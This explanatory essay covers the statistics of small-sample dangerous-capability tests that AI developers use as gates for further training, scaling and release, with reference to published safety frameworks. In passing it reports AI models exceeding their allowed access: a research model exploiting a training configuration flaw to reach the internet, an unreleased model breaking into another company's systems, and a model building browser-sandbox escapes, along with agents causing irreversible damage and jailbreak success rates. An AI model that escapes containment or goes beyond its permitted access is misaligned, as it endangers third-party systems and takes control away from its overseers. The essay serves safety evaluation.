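# Small-sample safety tests as gates for scaling AI models: how reliable they are and how to design them

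## What a staged safety gate is and what it decides

A staged safety gate is a point in an AI model's development where the developer tests the model for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and uses the result to decide whether to train it further, build a larger model or let more people use it. The gate is staged because the developer repeats the test whenever the model has grown more capable or is about to reach more users. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these gates mostly under rules they wrote themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies that have published such rules and notes that new legislation increasingly bases reporting duties on those rules.

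Suppose a developer worries that its model could carry out a network intrusion from start to finish. Staff build practice networks, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and let it try. Each attempt is a trial, which a grader marks as a success or a failure. Staff compare the number of successes with a limit they set beforehand. If the count is within the limit, the developer goes on to the next stage. Otherwise, the developer can stop, or it can add safeguards and go ahead once it has reason to think they work. Safeguards can include filters on user requests, tighter security around the model's files, and monitoring of the model's actions.

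Adding safeguards changes what the next test has to measure. A clean capability test supports the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Once that claim has failed, the developer needs evidence that neither the model nor someone misusing it can get past the safeguards, so each trial becomes an attempt to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage from training to release. The counting works the same way in both kinds of test.

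### Three decisions that a gate can serve

Some gates decide whether a training run may continue. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A model that practises with real tools can do damage well before it is released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the release of a model at the "High" capability level until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the risks. It required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

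Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the distinction. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a research model exploited a configuration flaw during training to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can cut off further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Wrongly deciding to continue at this kind of gate puts the developer's own network at risk first, and then any systems that network can reach.

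Deciding whether to train a larger model is harder, because that model does not exist yet. The developer has to infer what it will be able to do from tests of the current model, usually leaving a safety margin for any gain in ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this decision in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from text) of its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training the next generation, and that no incident prompted the delay. The delay therefore came from the state of the safeguards rather than from a dangerous test result.

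The remaining decision is whether to widen access. OpenAI describes three stages: research, where models run in sandboxes (closed computing environments); internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training. As access widens, it relies more on alignment (the model's disposition to act as intended) and on controls built into the surrounding system. OpenAI held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's standards.

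Widening access to a model can greatly increase the risk even if the model itself doesn't change. A model that succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand attempts will produce no successes in a 20-trial test 98% of the time. But if users make a hundred thousand attempts, about a hundred attempts will succeed. A test result good enough to justify another week of training in a sandbox may therefore be far too weak to justify a public release.

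Access also includes use in the developer's own research. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei wants legislation to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A waiting period has no pass mark, and it allows time for a longer test without requiring one.

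### How developers' rules have changed

Early proposals tied testing to the growth of the training run. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues advised developers to increase compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, no more than about threefold between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts gains from better algorithms as well as more computation. It also specified testing every three months, 1% of compute for elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's full ability) and a sixfold buffer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

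The October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger and extended the time limit to six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. It replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements, and the tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer.

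The complaint about frequency is worth taking seriously because, with a fixed testing budget, doubling the number of gates halves the trials at each and makes each gate weaker. The argument about the buffer is less convincing. Not knowing how large the buffer should be is at least as good a reason to set a generous one as to specify no number.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic fully rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months rather than with every release. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.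 It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research.

That last period starts when the model is already in use inside the company, so it sets a deadline for publication but doesn't delay the model's use. The policy still contains a gate in the proper sense, since a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments, but it no longer sets an interval between tests. It also no longer includes an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic commits to delay in certain scenarios that depend on its competitors, for instance when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It argues that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace.

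OpenAI has been adding checkpoints earlier in development. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, had paused two weeks of RL training aimed at deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the industry's older frameworks had focused on deploying finished models. He said OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case before any frontier RL run it expects to meaningfully raise a model's capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

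A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation for any frontier RL run to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases aspirational because new and unforeseen behaviour appears at each level of capability. The three-stage reviews followed on 18 November.

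In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building past each threshold. Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that the measure would be perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text), alongside other evaluations.

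Perplexity is attractive here because a developer can compute it over millions of words, so chance has little effect on the result. But it measures general ability. Establishing what a given perplexity implies about hacking or deceiving a monitor still requires trials of the dangerous behaviour itself, which are scarce.

Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's proposal of 30 November gives a sample size or an acceptable error rate. OpenAI states the requirement in words rather than numbers in the introduction to its September guidelines, and it describes the November reviews as a judgement on whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model’s capabilities and access". Amodei's legislative proposal would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but Diario TI observes that he gives no values for those thresholds. A reader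 of the Anthropic policy or the 30 November proposal cannot calculate how often a dangerous model would pass, because that requires knowing the number of trials and the pass mark.

### The statistics of twenty trials

The following illustrative calculations use a test of 20 trials in which the model never succeeds. They assume that the trials are independent and that the model has the same chance of success in each.

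That chance is the model's success rate, written p. The developer can't observe p directly, only a count of successes, which varies randomly from one run of the test to another. Because of this sampling variation, the same model can look harmless in one run and alarming in the next. A model with a true success rate of 10% will average two successes in 20 trials, but it will score none in 12% of such tests, one in 27%, two in 29%, three in 19%, and four or more in the remaining 13%.

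An upper confidence bound turns the count into a statement about p. It is the highest success rate still compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence, here 95% and one-sided, meaning that only the upper limit matters. For no successes in n trials, one looks for the value of p at which a clean sheet would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 20, the bound is 13.9% if there are no successes and 21.6% if there is one. The 95% confidence level means that, over many tests, bounds computed this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this model's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 13.9%. That probability would also depend on what one believed about the model before the test.

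To turn the bound into a gate, the developer needs a danger threshold and an acceptance number. The danger threshold, p0, is the success rate at or above which the model should not pass. The acceptance number, c, is the largest number of successes with which a model still passes. If p0 is 10%, a test of 20 trials cannot show at 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, because even zero successes leave a bound of 13.9%.

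A developer might still adopt the rule "no successes in 20, go ahead", which can go wrong in two ways. False clearance means passing a model whose success rate is at or above the 10% threshold. For a model exactly at 10%, the chance of this is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. False alarm means stopping a model below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 2%, which this developer would accept, succeeds at least once in 33.2% of tests and is stopped. For a gate that requires evidence of safety, power is the chance of passing an acceptable model, which is 66.8% here.

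Allowing one success makes life easier for good and bad models alike:

| True success rate | Chance of passing, no successes allowed | Chance of passing, one success allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 2% | 66.8% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 73.6% |
| 10% (danger threshold) | 12.2% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The looser rule raises the power at a 2% success rate from 66.8% to 94.0% and more than triples the chance of clearing a model that sits on the danger threshold. With the number of trials fixed at 20, moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while running more independent trials can reduce both.

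The 12.2% is the chance that a dangerous model passes the strict gate, not the share of passing models that are dangerous. If one in ten models arriving at the gate had a success rate of 10% and the rest had 2%, about 2% of those that passed would be dangerous. If half the arriving models had the 10% success rate, the figure would be about 15%. A developer whose models are getting more capable with every generation should expect this share to rise, even if the test stays the same.

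### Why developers run so few trials

More trials solve much of the problem, and there is no need to stop at 20 when a test asks short questions whose answers a program can check. But the most worrying capabilities can seldom be tested this way, as the definitions in Anthropic's policy show.

One of its thresholds concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. Testing this directly requires human participants to attempt safe substitutes for the dangerous steps, some with the model and some without it. If each participant's project counts as one trial, running 20 trials in each group requires recruiting and supervising 40 people.

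Another threshold concerns models that could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of such specialists, and graders have to come from a similarly small pool of people who can tell a workable plan from a plausible-looking failure. If grading one transcript takes an expert three hours, 20 trials need 60 hours, which is manageable, but 300 trials need 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one person.

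Long agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps using tools, face a different limit, which is the time staff need to prepare and check them. Copies of a model can work in parallel, so twenty day-long attempts need not take twenty days, though each attempt adds to the computing cost. But staff must build realistic environments and check whether a failed attempt reflects the model's limits or a broken tool. Elicitation, which involves changing the instructions or tools to get better performance, is also slow because staff must wait another day to see whether a change helped.

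Release dates can also put pressure on safety testing. In April 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness there, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation reduces the effort of trials that a machine can run and grade, but it helps much less with a study that needs forty participants or a scarce virologist. Anthropic's experience with its three-month cadence suggests that the same time pressure can arise without competition, because its own safety policy set the deadline.

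The delays of late 2026 loosen that constraint somewhat, since six weeks is long enough to grade a good many transcripts. But Anthropic may not use the time that way. Mathur reports that the delays are meant to improve protection of the model's files and strengthen alignment, and neither requires a larger test.

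## Stating what a passed test must rule out

Suppose a model succeeds twice in 20 trials and the danger threshold is 10%. Whether it passes depends on what the developer assumed before running the test.

A developer who presumes the model is safe will stop it only if the results would be surprising for a safe model. At the usual 5% standard, that takes at least five successes, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% scores five or more in only 4.3% of such tests. The model with two successes therefore passes. A model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the threshold, would also pass 63% of the time.

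A developer who presumes the model is dangerous will pass it only if a dangerous model would be unlikely to produce the same results. A dangerous model is too likely to complete this test without a failure, so no result can clear the model. The developer would need at least 29 trials to make a pass possible.

The presumption also changes whether a developer gains by testing less. Under the presumption of safety, a test cut to five trials stops a model only if it succeeds at least three times. A model with a 30% success rate then passes 84% of the time, up from 24% with 20 trials. Under the presumption of danger, the developer gains nothing by cutting the test, because a smaller test is even less able to clear a model.

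*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of irreversible damage by AI agents, reports a real case of this. The most capable model in the study did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. If that is the true rate, an auditor who took a clean result as proof of safety would miss the problem 84% of the time with one run and 43% of the time with five independent runs.

### Absence as the claim to prove

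In 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, put the burden of proof into a formula. They treat "the model cannot do this" as a claim that its success rate p is below a safety threshold p0, and ask when k successes in n independent trials justify it. This is a one-sided test in which the developer starts from the hypothesis it hopes to reject:

H0: p ≥ p0 (dangerous), against H1: p < p0 (acceptable).

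At the 5% standard, the developer may reject H0 if a model exactly at p0 would score k or fewer successes in at most 5% of tests. Under this rule, the gate stays shut if the developer can't reject H0, because the developer has failed to show that the model is safe. Failing to reject H0 doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The paper also gives a sequential version of the test and applies the method to published evaluations.

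*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a good reason to start from danger. In mainstream AI research, one success is enough to show that a system can do something. Alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, and no number of failed attempts fully settles that. The paper therefore treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests.

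*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and lists an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limits of evaluations. This is true of a model's ability in general, but clean trials do put an upper bound on p, the success rate with particular tasks, tools and prompts. That bound doesn't cover what someone with better tools could achieve, so the claim that a gate tests has to specify the test conditions as well as the threshold.

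Developers haven't always assumed that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described Google DeepMind's practice as checking whether an unprotected model has the capability to cause severe harm and introducing mitigations only if it does. Taken literally, that puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. But they also want to use the results in a safety case arguing that the model lacks the capability, which requires evidence that the capability is absent. If a test is too small to find the capability, the rule would let developers skip mitigations, but the result wouldn't support the safety case.

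*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes the developer responsible for arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a separate evaluator assesses the argument. It also recommends that evaluators review a "risk case" that argues the opposite.

### From a threat model to a danger threshold

A real threshold has to come from a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. A figure of 10% is only convenient for arithmetic. Clymer and colleagues describe how to turn a threat model into a test. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out strategies for causing the harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model on the tasks and checks whether it still fails. The argument that a failing model can't cause the harm holds only if fine-tuning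 reliably brings out the model's abilities and the red team is nearly as inventive as real attackers.

The threshold then depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. To find p0, the developer decides what overall chance T it will tolerate and solves for p:

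p0 = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/K).

For an attacker with 100 attempts and a tolerated chance of 5%, p0 is about 0.05%. Establishing that limit at 95% confidence takes about 5,840 trials with no successes. The table gives rounded results for other assumptions, including a tolerance of 0.1%.

| Attempts available (K) | p0 if T is 5% | Clean trials to establish it | p0 if T is 0.1% | Clean trials to establish it |
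|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 585 | 0.01% | 29,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5,840 | 0.001% | 299,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 58,400 | 0.0001% | 2,990,000 |

At the 5% tolerance, the developer needs about 58 clean trials for each attempt the attacker can make, so twenty clean trials don't support the claim even for an attacker with one attempt. If a single success anywhere would be the disaster, K has to include everyone's attempts, and it grows as the developer widens access.

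The stricter tolerance comes from Clymer and colleagues, who give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment period and recommend lower limits for more extreme harms. But completing a test task is seldom a catastrophe in itself. An intruder who gets into a network may find nothing worth taking, and someone with a workable pathogen protocol must still obtain materials and avoid arrest. If one completed intrusion in fifty would lead to catastrophe, a 0.1% limit on catastrophe allows roughly a 5% chance of a completed intrusion, and the number of clean trials required for 100 attempts falls from 299,000 to about 5,840.

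That factor of fifty replaces 293,000 trials, and no trial in the test measures it. I expect most disputes about a p0 derived this way to be about such factors, which is a reason for developers to publish them.

### When retries are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attacks break this assumption in several ways, so the formula's result can be too high or too low.

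Some targets are easier than others. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time against one target in ten and never against the rest, so its average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts on one randomly chosen target has about a 10% chance of success, compared with the 63% from the formula. An attacker who tries 200 different targets once each does have a 63% chance. The threat model therefore has to specify whether the attacker needs a particular victim or any victim will do.

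Attackers also learn from failure. If the success rate starts at 0.5% and doubles after every 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 200 rises to 98%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each probe is shaped by the last. If the expected attack is a campaign of this kind, the developer should test whole campaigns, define p as the success rate of a campaign, and let K be the number of campaigns.

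A failed attempt may also end the attack. If each failure carries a 10% chance of detection and detection shuts the attacker out, a model with a 0.5% success rate per attempt succeeds at most 4.8% of the time, however many attempts the attacker planned. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, links this situation to skilled groups, often working for states, that target one live system. A failure can alert the defenders or close the route permanently, so these groups need a high chance of success within a few attempts. Criminals who try many systems and lose little by failing fit the formula better.

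### What an attempt costs

An attacker who can retry freely can make as many attempts (K) as their budget allows. Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In its tests of one leading model, a cryptography challenge had a 1.7% success rate and cost $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. A challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw had a higher success rate, 4.16%, but cost more per success, $965, because each run cost $40.18.

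These prices fill the gap in the threat model. Under the independence assumption, an attacker with $1,000 can afford 262 attempts at the cryptography challenge and has a 99% chance of at least one success. The same budget buys 24 attempts at the network challenge, with a 64% chance of at least one success. The $965 is an average, so an attacker with exactly that much can easily spend it all without a success.

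A passed test can also become outdated when runs get cheaper, even if the model hasn't changed. If the price of a run falls tenfold, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts, so p0 falls about tenfold and the developer needs about ten times as many clean trials to support the old claim.

When a model never solves a task, the expected cost per success can't be calculated, and Irregular treats the task as a likely capability boundary. A small test is too weak to support that conclusion. Irregular also says testers should report what they spent before giving up, since failing after spending $10,000 means far more than failing after spending $2. The upper confidence bound quantifies the difference. After n trials without a success, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. That lower bound is roughly $3,300 if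 testers spent $10,000 and 67 cents if they spent $2.

Irregular concedes that the measure has weaknesses. A sophisticated attacker may have cheaper tools than the tester, and a live system with active defences may cost more to break into than a practice system. The measure is still a better starting point for K than a round number.

### Weighing the two errors

The 5% standard is a convention. A developer could instead decide how much evidence it needs by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake, as Kaur does. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is dangerous, given the test results, are no higher than 1 to L.

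If an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as a delay and the developer starts from even odds, a clean test has to shift the odds towards safety a hundredfold to justify deployment. Kaur calculates that a shift this large in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% takes 915 trials without harm. For rates a hundred times smaller, it takes 92,097.

The 20-trial test looks poor by this standard. If a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of trials and an acceptable one in 2%, seeing no successes in 20 trials multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 5.5. Starting from even odds, passing the model makes sense only if clearing a dangerous model is at most 5.5 times as bad as failing an acceptable one. If it were 100 times as bad, passing the model would require 55 trials with no successes.

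This approach makes the burden of proof a matter of degree, which seems right in principle. But it needs a starting belief, which the developer usually supplies. A developer that starts at nine to one in favour of safety needs 29 clean trials instead of 55. One that starts at a hundred to one needs none, because its starting belief already meets the standard. The fixed test of p against p0 is cruder, but a developer can't reduce the number of trials it requires by being optimistic.

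*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers use studies of human participants to measure harmful uplift, the extra ability to do harm that people gain from a model beyond what existing tools give them. Its measure, U, is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. Such studies normally start from the assumption of no uplift, so a small study tends to find none. The paper treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. It therefore calls for at least 95% power, meaning at least a 95% chance of detecting uplift if it is as large as the smallest effect of safety concern, for example a U of 5.

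When a study finds no significant effect, they ask for an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. The usual method is two one-sided tests. The researcher sets a lower and an upper limit in advance, and concludes that the effect is negligible only after rejecting both the hypothesis that it is below the lower limit and the hypothesis that it is above the upper one. Only the upper limit matters for a safety gate, so the procedure reduces to the test of p against p0, with uplift in place of the success rate.

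Suppose 2 of 20 people complete a task without the model and 5 of 20 complete it with the model. The estimated U is 2.5, with an approximate 95% upper bound of about 9, so the study can't rule out the fivefold uplift it was meant to look for. A careless report would still say that the study found no uplift, because the difference isn't statistically significant (a one-sided exact test gives a probability of 0.20).

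A U of 5 shouldn't become a universal threshold, though. If a quarter of people succeed without help, U cannot exceed 4 even when everyone succeeds with the model. A limit on the difference between the two success rates would catch that case.

The starting hypothesis also explains an apparent disagreement about testing several capabilities at once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this, including Bonferroni, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. A correction makes danger harder to detect in a study that starts by assuming no uplift, but it makes clearance harder in a test that starts by assuming danger. If a gate opens only when the model passes on every capability, no correction is needed to keep false clearance at 5%, because a model that is dangerous in any one respect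 must still pass the test for that capability. A correction is needed when a developer publishes ten separate claims of absence and wants all ten to be true.

Needless stops also waste money and time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's stricter standards for research environments caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to secured environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that the stop had delayed some safety research. This case shows how disruptive a stop can be, but it isn't evidence of a false alarm, since the incident was real. It also doesn't give a value for L, which would require an estimate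 of the harm avoided as well.

### Precautionary classification

A developer that cannot rule out danger can classify the model as dangerous and apply the matching safeguards while the question is still open, rather than ignore the doubt or abandon the model. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests that serve as early warnings. A model must do well on all three to be rated High, but doing so doesn't prove that it is High, partly because the practice networks have no active defenders. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one set, and OpenAI judged them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex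 met all three thresholds. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

The rule makes the presumption of danger workable because it doesn't require thousands of clean trials before work can proceed, but it is only as good as its canaries. In one of the three sets, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that fails all 16 could still have a success rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence. Until a canary trips, a failure to detect danger counts in the model's favour, and the burden of proof is back on whoever suspects danger.

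OpenAI applied similar caution to scoring its biology tests. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so that a model that declines to answer doesn't appear incapable. In the same document, it ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement based on the model's performance on coding and research-engineering tasks. OpenAI therefore applied precaution only where the results had reached the warning level.

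Readers can easily mistake a precautionary label for a finding. Fortune (2026) quoted both OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence and a post in which Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who saw only the post would think that OpenAI had measured the capability. Developers should publish the reason for a classification with the label, because a model shown to be dangerous needs different follow-up tests from one not shown to be safe.

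Precaution is attractive largely because it makes false alarms less disruptive. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards included sending high-risk requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page predicted that this would affect a very small portion of traffic. Even a modest suspicion justifies a classification when a mistake would cause so little disruption.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the next level up, "Critical", for Astra, a model still in development. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's response was more burdensome than at the level below. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements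 and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI was no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user account. A few expert-led demonstrations were enough to support the Critical label, though thousands of clean trials might not have been enough to rule it out. Because OpenAI had acted on the doubt, it was already putting tighter controls in place when the proof arrived.

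A developer still needs a threshold after classifying a model as dangerous. Once OpenAI accepted that Astra was dangerous, the case for release rested on its safeguards, and repeated attempts make those more likely to fail too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 59% for its predecessor. If the remaining 8.5% were the success rate of independent attempts, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through within ten tries and a 93% chance within thirty. OpenAI also uses classifiers and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. Locking an account after a few suspicious requests lowers K, the number of attempts, which can improve safety more than raising the refusal rate by a few points, provided the attacker can't simply open a new account.

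## Choosing the number of trials at one stage

Once a developer has chosen a danger threshold and a confidence level, it can calculate how many trials it needs before running any. The calculation starts with the case in which the model never succeeds, because that case requires the fewest trials to allow scaling. The figures here assume that trials are independent and have the same success rate, since correlated trials provide less information.

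### Clean trials and the rule of three

The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the 20-trial test. For 95% confidence, the developer sets p at the danger threshold, requires a chance of at most 5%, and solves for n:

(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p0 the logarithm of 1 − p0 is close to −p0. The developer therefore needs about 3/p0 clean trials. Equivalently, n clean trials leave open any success rate up to about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

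| Danger threshold (p0) | Rule of three | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 60 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The approximation is slightly cautious because it always overestimates the limit. After 20 trials with no successes, it gives a limit of 15%, compared with an exact 13.9%. After ten, it gives 30%, compared with 25.9%, so a model that fails ten times in a row could still succeed about one time in four.

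Surgeons have made the mistake that the rule guards against. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation on the basis of one such series.

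The table also shows that raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while lowering the threshold tenfold takes ten times as many. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early clinical research, recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because the formula works at any confidence level, with 0.01 replacing 0.05 for 99% confidence.

A reader should also check whether a published bound is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit after 20 clean trials is 16.8% rather than the one-sided 13.9%. Statistical software often gives the two-sided version by default. A developer who relied on it would need 36 clean trials, not 29, to bring the upper limit below 10%.

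A small test can also create a false pattern in the results. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models react when their tools fail, scheduled the failures at random. At the three lowest failure rates, no tool failed in any of the 90 cells of the experiment because there were too few trials. A chart of these results would have looked just like the collapse in the models' reaction that the researchers had predicted at low rates. A developer could similarly misread a chart in which success falls to zero on the hardest tasks, because those tasks cost the most to run and often get the fewest trials.

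Very rare behaviour requires an impractical number of trials. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs that occur once in a million responses. About one in 100,000 ten-response tests would reveal such an output, and ruling out that rate at 95% confidence takes about three million responses with no unsafe output. The paper instead trains a model to predict how many responses a prompt will take to produce an unsafe one, and calibrates the prediction as a lower bound. These bounds could help a developer decide which prompts need more trials.

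### Allowing some successes

When a model is presumed dangerous until shown to be safe, the smallest test that can pass it will often stop safe models. With the threshold p0 at 5%, a developer can run 59 trials and pass the model only if it never succeeds. A model exactly at the threshold then passes 4.8% of the time, which is within the 5% limit on passing a dangerous model. But a model with a true success rate of 1%, which the developer would be happy to let through, fails 45% of the time.

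Allowing a success in the same 59 trials would raise false clearance to about 20%, so the developer has to raise the acceptance number (c) and the number of trials together. For each c, it looks for the smallest n at which a model on the threshold has at most a 5% chance of c or fewer successes:

Σ C(n, i) p0ⁱ (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to c.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. The following plans all keep the probability of false clearance at or below 5% for a threshold of 5%.

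| Successes allowed (c) | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

With 181 trials and up to four successes allowed, the 1% model passes 96% of the time. Although this rule looks looser, it is no easier for a dangerous model to pass, because that model would average nine successes in 181 trials and would seldom have four or fewer. In a longer test, the expected counts for the two models are further apart, so the developer can set the pass mark between them.

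Most of the gain comes from the first few permitted successes. Allowing the first requires 34 more trials and raises the 1% model's chance of passing by 21 percentage points. Allowing the fourth requires 28 more and adds three points. Whether the fourth is worth the extra trials depends on how good the developer expects its models to be. If an acceptable model is likely to have a true rate of 2%, it fails even the 181-trial plan 30% of the time, and raising its chance of passing to 90% takes 311 trials with nine successes allowed.

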